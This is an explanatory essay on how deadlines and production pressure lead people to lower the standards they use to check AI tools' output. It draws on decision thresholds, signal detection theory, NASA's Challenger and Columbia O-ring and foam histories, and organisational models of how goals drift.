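# How Pressure for Results Lowers the Standards People Apply to AI Reliability

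## What does it mean for a reliability standard to erode?

Anyone who relies on an AI tool has to decide, openly or by habit, how much error to accept and how much effort to spend looking for it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied people who watch for rare faults, and medicine has long had rules for deciding when a test is worth doing. Many more people face this choice now that AI tools write code, summarise documents and recommend decisions in ordinary workplaces. A common worry is that people under pressure to deliver accept more error than they once did, and go on accepting it after the pressure has passed.

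Suppose a team at an insurance company uses an AI tool to summarise about 400 medical reports a week. In January the team checks every summary against the original report. By June it checks one in twenty. The team may have become careless, but those two figures are also consistent with other explanations. The tool may have got much better in March, a manager may have decided in writing to accept more mistakes for the sake of faster payments, or the staff may care as much as before but have less time.

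Some terms help here. An *operator* is whoever uses or supervises an AI tool in real work, whether a person at a screen or the organisation that sets the rules for its use. *Production pressure* means demands for speed, volume or results that compete with time spent on checking. The operator's *acceptance threshold* is the error rate, or the level of doubt, at which the operator stops relying on the tool's output and checks or rejects it. The *written standard* is the threshold stated in a rule, policy or contract, and the *working standard* is the threshold that people's behaviour shows they apply. If the insurer's manual still requires a check of every summary in June, the written standard has stayed put while the working standard has moved. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the process by which a group comes to treat such a known departure as acceptable is normalization of deviance.)

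Real users describe something similar in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents. Participants adjusted their checking to suit the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless."

### When a check is worth making

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of checking. A check prevents the loss only when the output is wrong and the check finds the error, so its expected benefit is p × d × L. Checking pays when

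p × d × L > c

and dividing both sides by d × L gives the acceptance threshold:

p* = c / (d × L)

If checking a summary takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and an uncaught error takes 1,000 minutes (nearly 17 hours) to fix later, the threshold error rate is 10 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 1.25%. When the tool is wrong more often than that, every summary is worth checking.

Now a deadline arrives. The check still takes ten minutes, but it delays other work that has become urgent, so the operator counts it as 80 minutes lost. The threshold becomes 80 / 800, or 10%. The operator is as careful as before and still thinks an error does the same harm, but now accepts an error rate eight times as high. If the tool is in fact wrong 5% of the time, a check is worth 40 minutes on average, so it makes sense for the same person to check everything in a quiet month and nothing in a busy one. Haste can also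 lower d. If a hurried check finds only 40% of errors, the threshold doubles again, to 20%, because each check prevents less harm.

Doctors know this reasoning from Pauker and Kassirer's model. As *The threshold model revisited* describes it, a doctor should treat the patient once the probability of disease passes the point of indifference between treating and not treating. Pauker and Kassirer added a testing threshold for tests that sometimes give the wrong answer, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes as the probability of disease at which a doctor has no preference between running the test and ruling the disease out. This testing threshold closely resembles the checking threshold above, with the accuracy of the test in the role of d.

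Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people using AI reason at least roughly this way. They argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they stand to gain, so overreliance is a strategic choice rather than an inevitable feature of human thinking.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) let the length of the check vary and found the same kind of threshold. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair and ten hours to undo once it slips through, checking takes more time than it saves when the tool is wrong less than about 0.85% of the time. Lijo also tested the rule on an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs. Its prompt set a full check at 27 minutes and an escaped error at 600, which puts the break-even error rate at 4.5%. At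 a stated error rate of 2%, the model checked nothing in three-quarters of its reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them. This is one model following figures that Lijo wrote into its prompt, so it is weak evidence about people.

Almost none of those reviews checked only part of a brief. Similarly, under the simple formula, if every output is equally likely to be wrong, either all of them are worth checking or none is. A team that checks one summary in twenty must be doing something the formula doesn't cover, perhaps picking out summaries that look doubtful or sampling at random to monitor the error rate.

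### Four changes that look alike

In the deadline example, the team's threshold rose. An outsider could see much the same thing if the team had become less attentive, if the tool had improved and the team had justifiably come to trust it more, or if someone had openly decided to take more risk.

A higher threshold and weaker attention both let more errors through. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions from uncertain evidence, can tell them apart. It describes a reviewer by two numbers. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and not the same as the d above, measures how different wrong and sound outputs look to the reviewer. The *criterion* is how much sign of an error it takes before the reviewer rejects an output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying this pair to people who oversee AI. The criterion is directly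 linked to the cost formula because in the standard theory, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out, the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. Pressure that raises the cost of rejecting an output should therefore move the criterion, even if the reviewer's sensitivity stays the same.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 84% of wrong outputs and, by mistake, 16% of sound ones. Under the usual assumption of two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity is 2 and the line for rejecting an output sits midway between the curves' centers. If the line moves by one standard deviation, so that the reviewer needs more evidence to reject an output, the reviewer catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects only about 2% of sound outputs. If the line stays midway but sensitivity halves, the reviewer catches 69% of errors and wrongly rejects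 31% of sound outputs. Missed errors rise in both cases, but wrongful rejections fall in the first and rise in the second. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this point about vigilance research, where many studies have recorded only the share of targets that people caught. The insurer could run the test by planting summaries with known errors, mixing in sound ones that look odd, and counting how many of each are rejected.

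Experiments confirm that a criterion can move without a clear change in performance. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in sets of sixteen words, some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, although neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. In two of the three groups with recommendations, the criterion also fell between the training and testing phases. People who knew the task better had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different. The study measured the criterion for accepting a theme, not for catching an AI's mistake, so the result applies to oversight only by analogy.

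A standard can also shift towards strictness. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit another model's recommendations, which came with accounts of how it had reached them, in varying detail. The auditors caught at least 99% of planted errors at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew longer, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible auditor wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

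In practice, a shifted criterion is harder to tell apart from lost sensitivity than the arithmetic suggests. People who watch for rare faults raise few false alarms to begin with, so when their criterion shifts, false alarms can't fall much further and the drop in catches can look like lost sensitivity. The reviewer may also not have looked. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, points out that a spell of not looking removes both catches and false alarms, and so resembles a shifted criterion combined with lost sensitivity. In 1963, two research teams reached opposite conclusions about whether the criterion or sensitivity was changing, and the dispute continues. When later researchers re-analysed one large data set with a method that allowed for lapses, they found evidence of lapses instead of lost sensitivity. Unlike the old laboratory tasks,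 software can record whether a reviewer opened the source document at all.

Lijo's experiment contains an unusually clean case of not looking. In one set of briefs the drafts were wrong 30% of the time, but the instructions put the rate at 3%. The AI reviewer then checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, against none when the reviewer had the true rate. Every review that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it. Nothing had happened to the costs or to the reviewer's ability to recognise a mistake; it had the wrong value of p. (In people, checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants goes by the name of automation complacency.)

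A real fall in p is still the right reason to check less. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models advice-taking and finds that a general readiness to accept AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt them when the person is more accurate. Knowing better where the errors are can also justify lighter checking. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks from financial services through four families of models and estimated how much output a person would have to review to keep the remaining errors within 1%. With answers alone, the figure was 100%, because a reviewer could not pick out the doubtful ones. When the tool also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the figure fell to about 49%, and the 1% limit held in 17 of 20 configurations, although the version with citations was slightly less accurate (94.8% against 96.2%).

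A justified update rests on a long enough record of errors from before the checking fell off. At an error rate of 1.25%, with checks that find 80% of errors, one check in a hundred finds an error on average. The chance that k checks in a row find nothing is 0.99 to the power k, which drops below 5% when k reaches about 300. So the insurer's team needs about 300 clean checks, on the same kind of summary and the same version of the tool, before it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the threshold. For checks that miss nothing, Lijo's general rule is that the number needed is roughly three divided by the threshold. The team could have collected 300 clean checks within a week at January's pace, but would need fifteen weeks at June's pace of twenty checks a week.

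People often become confident much sooner than that. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature said they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. Those who expected to save more time were somewhat more willing. These answers describe intentions rather than observed behaviour, but a short trial could hardly have given anyone 300 clean checks.

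An open decision to take more risk should leave a dated document, either a change to the written standard or a *waiver*, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting the standard. Someone with the authority to accept the extra losses signs it before the behaviour changes. A memo that appears in July to explain what the staff have done since April does not count. Asking the staff what they intended is a poor substitute for the document, because participants in *Looks Fine to Me* would deliberately hand over their judgement to the AI in one situation and fail to notice weak oversight in another.

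### Which of these changes count as erosion

A reliability standard erodes when people loosen it, in writing or in practice, and the change lasts without better evidence about the tool to justify it.

Without the condition about evidence, any fall in checking would count as erosion, including sensible ones. If the insurer's tool improved until it was wrong only once in a thousand summaries, a ten-minute check would save less than one minute on average, and checking every summary would waste the team's time. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) argues more generally that nobody can judge whether people rely too much on an automated system without first defining how much checking would be best. Its example is a factory inspector looking for the one chocolate bar in several hundred that an AI might have missed.

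The condition about time separates erosion from the ordinary working of the formula. A threshold that rises to 10% in a busy month and returns to 1.25% afterwards has followed the time lost to checking, though it may have risen too far. Suppose instead that the deadline passes and the time lost to a check falls back to 10 minutes, but the team carries on as if it were still 80. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, skipping a check now loses the team 30 minutes on average, and a deadline no longer explains the skipped checks.

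The new threshold still counts as erosion even if the pressure never lifts. It is arguably reasonable in that case, because the operator's calculation keeps giving the same result, but the tool has not improved, and the calculation depends on whose losses it includes. The operator feels the burden of checking immediately, while the loss from a bad summary may fall on a claimant who receives too little money. An operator who counts only a tenth of that loss has a threshold of 12.5% even without a deadline, which is a larger shift than the deadline produced.

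Overestimating a tool's reliability can also waste more time than underestimating it. Lijo's model assumes that finding an error takes five minutes on average. When the tool's true error rate is more than ten times the threshold, a worker who believes the rate is a tenth of what it is appears to save about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once later repairs are counted. Overstating the error rate by the same factor wastes about 7 minutes. An organisation that measures only the time spent before repairs will see the larger loss as an improvement.

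A standard can also erode through an open decision, if it is permanently relaxed because of a deadline or a competitor's speed, with no new evidence about the tool. A waiver with an end date is not erosion, as long as the old standard does return. If the insurer rewrote its manual in July to require one check in twenty because that was what the staff already did, the written standard would have eroded too, and an auditor who compared the team's practice with the manual would find nothing wrong.

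## How do organisations come to accept errors they once ruled out?

Between 1981 and 1986, seals in the booster rockets of NASA's space shuttles came back from flight with damage that the design did not allow for. Each time, managers and engineers found reasons to call the damage acceptable. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan drew the idea of normalization of deviance from this case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Much of the evidence comes from the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission.

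### From no damage to acceptable damage

Each booster was a stack of steel sections. Two rubber O-rings at every joint held in the burning gas, the second as a backup, and a layer of putty kept the heat off both. NASA and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, did not expect hot gas to touch the rings and had planned to accept no damage to them.

In a 1977 test, before the first flight, the joint opened slightly under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Further tests showed that the gap could keep the backup ring from sealing. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, wrote memos against the design. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the gap would cause serious trouble, and the basic design stayed, with larger rings and thicker shims.

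NASA first found a burned ring after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981. Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into it, deeper than in any ring NASA later recovered from the joints between booster sections. Nobody raised the damage at the top-level review before the third flight. In December 1982, Marshall's managers conceded that the backup ring might not work. NASA required a working backup, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Two officials told the Commission's investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the man who signed it denied any connection.

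Two more rings came back eroded in February 1984, and this time Thiokol quantified how much erosion NASA could tolerate. It calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test. The next review relied on that margin of about 5% to approve a launch, accepting that some erosion might occur.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. For the first time, soot got past a primary ring in a joint between sections, and heat reached a backup ring. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leaks more likely, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". For the top-level review, the 18-page analysis was cut to a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The chart cited the 1984 review and listed the backup ring as a reason for confidence, although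 NASA had officially stopped counting on that ring two years earlier.

Erosion on a flight that April exceeded the limit. The primary ring in a booster's nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The backup ring held, though gas had eroded it too. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to stop a launch, then waived it for each of the next six flights. Mulloy blamed the leak test, which used so little pressure that the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. Later tests used a higher pressure.

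The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that let hot gas reach the rings. When Marshall raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with nozzle-ring damage rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 it reached 88%. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it, because they relied on the test to confirm that each ring could seal.

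### The last result becomes the standard

According to *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004), the same five steps recurred at NASA during these years: a sign of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, an engineering review, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. When the shuttle returned safely, the damage accepted in that review became a precedent for the next review. Reviewers therefore compared new damage with the damage NASA had last accepted, and no longer with the original expectation that there would be none.

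Mulloy told the Commission that the task under a launch constraint was to show that the latest observation was "within our experience base". But the experience base grew with every damaged ring, so one bad result could make the next easier to accept. A standard that works this way can loosen a great deal through small steps. If an insurer lets each review raise the accepted error rate by a quarter, a limit of 1.25% rises above 11% after ten reviews.

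Vaughan's theory explains this drift in three parts. The repeated decisions gave engineers and managers a shared belief that the joint was safe, which Vaughan calls the production of culture. The belief went unchallenged partly because of what Vaughan calls the culture of production. After years of tight budgets and a rising launch rate, compromises between cost, schedule and safety felt like ordinary engineering. One booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took up more of the working day than O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea, while "on the joints, we were just eroding O-rings." The third part, structural secrecy, kept doubts from reaching people higher up. Everyone knew about the damage, but a day of argument at the lowest level of review was reduced to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

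Each incident of damage was also easier to dismiss when it happened than it seems when the incidents are listed together. A fix often seemed to have worked because several undamaged flights followed it. Some incidents had causes that seemed unlikely to recur, such as record cold in Florida. Once damage became frequent, it came to look normal.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a forecast of about 26°F for the next morning's launch, Thiokol's engineers tried to stop this process. In a teleconference that the Commission later reconstructed from testimony, they recommended against launching with O-rings below 53°F. That was the temperature of the January 1985 flight, which had the worst soot, so even the engineers who wanted a delay were using the last accepted result as their limit.

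Mulloy testified that he had objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. A senior Marshall engineer was "appalled" by Thiokol's case but unwilling to launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended the launch, and the officials with the final say never heard about the argument.

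Lund later explained the reversal to the Commission. Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", which it couldn't do. The evidence was much the same before and after the break, apart from a reminder that rings with large cuts had sealed in tests. In signal detection terms, Thiokol had changed its criterion (how much evidence of danger it needed to oppose a launch) without any change in its sensitivity (how well it could tell a safe launch from an unsafe one).

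### Did NASA's managers know they were gambling?

The Commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks "apparently because they 'got away with it last time'". The phrase came from Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, who compared the decisions to Russian roulette. On this account, managers had put the schedule ahead of their engineers' warnings.

Vaughan began with the same view but gave it up about a year into the research, when she looked closely at three supposed violations of NASA's rules and found that all three complied with them. A waiver at NASA was a signed record of an exception granted after an extra review. The words "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman in the booster charts, also appeared in charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA's procedures required engineers to judge whether the remaining risks of an experimental vehicle were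 acceptable. The engineers who opposed the last launch had prepared the assessments that cleared earlier ones. Of the 15 working engineers on the teleconference, the Commission had called only the seven who opposed the launch to testify. Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct".

Boisjoly, who had read the manuscript, objected, "You make us sound like puppets." The Commission's own documents also cast doubt on the claim that managers followed the rules. Marshall's written definition from 1980 kept a launch constraint in force until someone had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights, and nozzle rings eroded on four of them. NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which apparently never learned of this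 one. Vaughan's evidence that managers did not hide their actions from colleagues is stronger than her evidence that they kept to every rule.

Whether the managers knew they were gambling matters more for blame than for deciding whether the standard eroded, since a lasting change without adequate evidence counts as erosion whatever they believed. But if Vaughan is even partly right, someone who looks for erosion by checking for broken rules will miss a good deal of it.

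### How much does a run of successes prove?

Mulloy's 24 successful flights sound like a strong argument. Suppose every flight has the same chance p of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. The largest p that leaves this chance at 5% or more is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

so 24 successes could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, that one flight in nine would be lost.

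The shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger could not settle a disagreement inside NASA about its risk. According to Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were, so the record favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3. Establishing that figure with 95% confidence would have taken some 300,000 flights without a loss. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%, before it ended in 2011.

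Besides the survival of earlier flights, NASA had tests and a mathematical model of how gas erodes the rubber rings. Feynman's strongest criticism is of how officials used the tests and model. Erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without cracking. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, because something is happening that the designers did not understand. The model's curve also missed some of the data it was fitted to by a factor of two, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising.

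A count of safe returns also leaves out how ring damage varied with temperature. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, a pattern appeared. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between sections, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would be about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission chose the cutoff after seeing the data, but Challenger's rings were at about 31°F, far below the cutoff.

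A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but by luck did not, which arguably describes the flights on which a primary ring failed or leaked. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that managers learn little from near misses because they judge them as successes and so feel safer. They distinguished this felt risk from the risk calculated from statistics. In their second experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so the researchers could isolate its effect on people's judgement. Later experiments extended the work to hurricane evacuations, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, with people of varying expertise. Such experiments can test how individuals react to a lucky escape, but they don't show how much meetings, precedents and launch schedules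 add.

### The same pattern in 2003

In January 2003 a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the shuttle's wing. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A few days later NASA's shuttle manager held up a similar-sized piece of foam, said "We were comfortable with it," and dismissed the foam as a likely cause.

Like the burned rings, foam debris had a long history. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* (2005) that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that engineers had repeatedly judged the foam safe to fly with, and that every safe return had strengthened this belief. NASA did halt flights for faults that plainly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine. But it did not adjust its schedule or budget to allow a thorough study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed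 to tolerate. Keeping to the schedule also helped NASA win money from Congress each year.

More broadly, the board found that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. After that accident, the agency moved some managers out, tracked anomalies more carefully and created a new safety office. But the safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and later decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the improvements.

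The Columbia accident, which had the same causes as Challenger 17 years earlier, supports Vaughan's theory but isn't fully independent evidence for it. Vaughan worked on the Columbia board's staff, and the board compared its evidence directly with Vaughan's earlier account of Challenger. That account made the pattern easier for investigators to recognise, but it may also have led them to see more of it than was there. Still, the long history of foam debris and the source of the safety offices' funding are facts that don't depend on the theory.

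### Normalization or ordinary learning?

Vaughan criticised the Commission for hindsight, which makes every step towards a disaster look like an obvious error. The theory has a related weakness. Vaughan studied the boosters because one had failed. The shuttle had about 60,000 components. More than 700 were in the same category of seriousness as the boosters, and "acceptable risk" was standard language in the charts. Nobody has counted how many of the other accepted anomalies led to harm. Studies of disasters can show how a standard slips, but not how often slipping ends badly or whether it is more common in organisations under pressure.

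Feynman made part of the missing comparison by checking whether parts of the shuttle that had worked had the same weaknesses, and he found that the main engines did. The original rule allowed an engine to run only half as long as two test engines had run without failure. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts, and the limit for one set of turbine blades became 1,375 seconds, the running time at which a crack had already appeared. Some then argued that a crack was not a failure as long as no blade broke. Feynman thought this might be true, since inspectors could find and replace cracked blades between flights, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking.

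Feynman found no sign that the people who wrote the shuttle's computer software were "gradually fooling" themselves into accepting lower standards. Programmers checked each new line of code, then each section, and then a separate group tested the finished product as a suspicious customer would. Everyone treated an error found at that stage as very serious, and it had happened only about six times. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the expensive tests because of this good record. The programmers also worked for NASA and faced constant requests for changes, so pressure alone doesn't explain why standards slipped elsewhere.

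The turbine blades show how hard it can be to tell normalization from learning. Engineers who build something new expect surprises. Vaughan said in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* that shuttle engineers "really learn by doing" and that they knew there would be anomalies, which it was their job to understand and correct. Some of the looser O-ring limits also rested on evidence. Mulloy told the Commission that later hot-gas tests had shown that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, up from 0.095.

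When a prediction fails, an organisation that is learning becomes less confident in the analysis behind it. In 1984 Thiokol predicted that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, but in 1985 one ring lost nearly twice that. Mulloy said the limit applied only to rings that sealed, and this one never had. That was a reasonable hypothesis about one ring. But the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, pointed out that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints between sections deserved suspicion too. NASA explained the failed prediction away, kept relying on the analysis and kept flying, and one of the joints between sections failed on Challenger.

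### What carries over to AI tools

Parts of this history could recur wherever people supervise an AI tool. A team can compare this month's error rate with last month's instead of the rate it first agreed to accept. A manager can ask a doubtful reviewer to prove that an output is wrong, when the rule used to require someone to show that it was right. Fixes can also mislead. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that repeated repairs to the O-ring joints seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. An operator who expects the next version of a tool to fix its errors has a similar reason to accept the current ones.

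But the insurer from the earlier example has far more data than NASA had. NASA had 24 flights to learn from in almost five years, and could not tolerate a single failure. The insurer handles 400 summaries in a week. If its staff checked them all with a method that catches every error, and found none, they could put the error rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, 24 flights without a failure would only put the failure rate below 11.7%. Staff can also find errors before anyone gets hurt. An operator with this much data has little reason to treat the absence of disasters as evidence of reliability.

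That advantage depends on someone checking the results. NASA recovered nearly all its boosters from the sea and took the joints apart, so its engineers saw the burned rings even when they drew the wrong conclusion. If nobody compares a bad summary with the original, its errors go unseen. The claimant may not know that the payment is too low, and a team that checks one summary in twenty never sees most of the tool's mistakes. People who use AI tools may therefore never receive the kind of warnings that people explain away in Vaughan's theory.

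Software also changes between uses. The putty and test pressures used for the shuttle's boosters changed too, but a supplier can replace the model behind an AI tool overnight, and the old record may then be little evidence of how reliable the new version is. Feynman warned that even small changes to one part of a program can cause errors in another, which is why the shuttle's programmers tested extensively after each change. If the supplier updates the tool every three months, the insurer's team, working at June's pace, will have only about 260 of the 300 clean checks it needs before an update forces it to restart the count.

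## Why might a standard lowered under pressure stay low?

If operators followed the checking formula, a standard that loosened before a deadline would recover by itself afterwards. But before the Challenger accident, NASA never returned to its original standard of no O-ring damage. Researchers have offered several explanations for why a loosened standard might stay loose, but they developed them for companies, ferries and military flights, not AI tools. The explanations suggest what to look for in people who use AI, but don't establish that those people behave this way.

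### Goals that follow results

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March argued that organisations revise their goals in the light of their results. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) summarise the theory, an organisation works from three reference points: its previous goal, its own past performance and the past performance of comparable organisations. One simple way to combine them is a weighted average:

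next goal = w₁ × previous goal + w₂ × own performance + w₃ × others' performance

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose the insurer wants no more than 1% of the summaries it uses to contain an error. Last month the figure was 5%, and the insurer believes that its competitors are at 3%. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its next goal is 2%. The accepted error rate has doubled in a month, although nobody has argued that 2% is safe.

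In *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (2002), Mezias, Chen and Murphy tested the theory with field data from one company. As in earlier experiments, they found that current goals depended on previous goals and on how far results had differed from those goals.

Revising goals this way is often sensible, since a company that never did so would keep targets it could not meet or had long since passed. If the weights in the average are fixed, the rule that loosens a goal after a bad month also tightens it after a good one, so the standard should drift back once results improve. The standard will stay low only if something else slows that return.

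### Cutting corners at a bank

Oliva and Sterman (2001), in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, found such an asymmetry in a major British bank's consumer loan centre. They built a mathematical model of how workload, staffing and service standards affected one another there, and calibrated it with archival data, statistical estimates, interviews and observation.

When requests come in faster than staff can handle them, staff can work longer hours or spend less time on each request. The centre's staff did both, but cut time per request more readily than they worked overtime. A loan officer, for example, might ask a customer fewer questions.

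The model also includes a norm for how long a request ought to take. When staff hurry for long enough, the shorter time becomes the norm. Oliva and Sterman let the norm fall and rise at different speeds, and estimated both from the data. The norm fell when the actual time fell, but hardly rose again when staff had more time. Temporary surges in demand therefore led to permanently lower standards, and the bank lost revenue.

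Oliva and Sterman trace the problem partly to the nature of services. Staff produce a service while the customer waits, so they can't build up a stock in quiet months, and a surge in demand falls directly on them. The quality of a service is also much harder to see than a saving in labour, so managers can mistake hurried work for higher productivity and plan staffing around it.

Staffing could also stop the insurer from reversing the change. In January, 400 checks of ten minutes each take about 67 hours a week, nearly two full-time jobs. By June, the team spends just over three hours a week on checks. If a manager moves two people to other work, the team can't return to January's practice after the deadline, even if everyone wants to. In the checking formula, a check still counts as 80 minutes instead of falling back to ten, because the team no longer has spare time. The temporary pressure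 would then be permanent, and it would be reasonable for each team member to skip checks.

Senge and Oliva (1993), in *Developing Theory of Service Quality/Service Capacity Interaction*, had already suggested that something like this was happening across the insurance industry. Insurers' expense ratios were falling while the cost of settling claims rose. The falling ratios looked like rising productivity, and Senge and Oliva accepted that technology explained some of the fall. But their central hypothesis was that insurers had underinvested in service capacity for years, so they investigated and negotiated claims less well and paid more in settlements and lawsuits than they had saved. The two trends alone can't establish this, because changes in the law, for instance, could also have raised the cost of settlements.

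The evidence from the bank is stronger, but it comes from a single lending centre and concerns time per request, which is only a stand-in for quality. Time spent checking an AI tool's output is also only a stand-in for quality, because a better tool can justify shorter checks.

### A worked example

The effect of a slow recovery is easiest to see with numbers. All the rates in this example are invented. Let S be the error rate that a team accepts and E the error rate in the work it actually lets through. Each month the team's standard closes a fraction k of the gap between them:

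next S = S + k × (E − S)

This is the weighted average from Cyert and March's theory without the term for other organisations. If E stays the same for n months, the remaining gap is the original gap multiplied by (1 − k)^n.

The team starts by accepting a 1% error rate. Pressure then pushes the actual rate to 5%, and each month the accepted rate moves a fifth of the way toward the actual rate. After six months the gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 4 × 0.8^6, or about 1.05, so the team accepts about 3.95%. When the pressure lifts, the actual rate returns to 1%, but the accepted rate now moves only a twentieth of the way toward it each month. After six calm months the accepted rate is still about 3.2%. A second six-month spell of pressure raises it to about 4.5%.

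The table compares this team with one that recovers as quickly as it slips.

| | Recovers a twentieth of the gap a month | Recovers a fifth of the gap a month |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| After six months of pressure | 3.95% | 3.95% |
| After six calm months | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| After six more months of pressure | 4.5% | 4.2% |

Without pressure, the slower team would need about four years to get from 3.95% back to 1.25%, the insurer's threshold before its deadline. If six months of pressure kept alternating with six months of calm, that team's standard would end up moving between about 3.7% and 4.7%, because it recovers much more slowly than it loosens. The faster team's standard would move between about 1.8% and 4.2%, so frequent busy spells can keep a standard loose for much of the time even when it tightens as quickly as it loosens.

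Recovery may be slower than in the example, where actual errors fall to 1% as soon as the pressure lifts, whatever error rate the team has come to accept. A team that accepts 4% may put in only enough effort to stay below 4%. Suppose that in calm months the slower team's actual error rate is halfway between 1% and its current standard. After six calm months, it would accept about 3.5% instead of 3.2%. If a team's actual error rate matches its standard, the standard will stay where it is, however quickly the team adjusts.

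### Drift without a busy spell

A standard can also slip when there is no surge in work. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) described everyday work as movement within a space bounded by financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People constantly vary how they do their jobs in small ways, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. There may be no equally steady pressure in the other direction.

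People often can't tell how close they are to that boundary, because well-designed systems have several layers of protection and losing one has no visible effect at first. How safe one person's shortcut is also depends on whether others have taken shortcuts. Suppose the insurer's tool gets five of its 400 weekly summaries wrong, and two reviewers independently check all of them and each catch 80% of the errors. About one wrong summary gets through every five weeks. If one reviewer stops checking, about one gets through every week. Neither reviewer sees those errors, so the one who stopped has no sign that anything has changed. If the second reviewer then also stops, assuming the first is still checking, all five get through each week.

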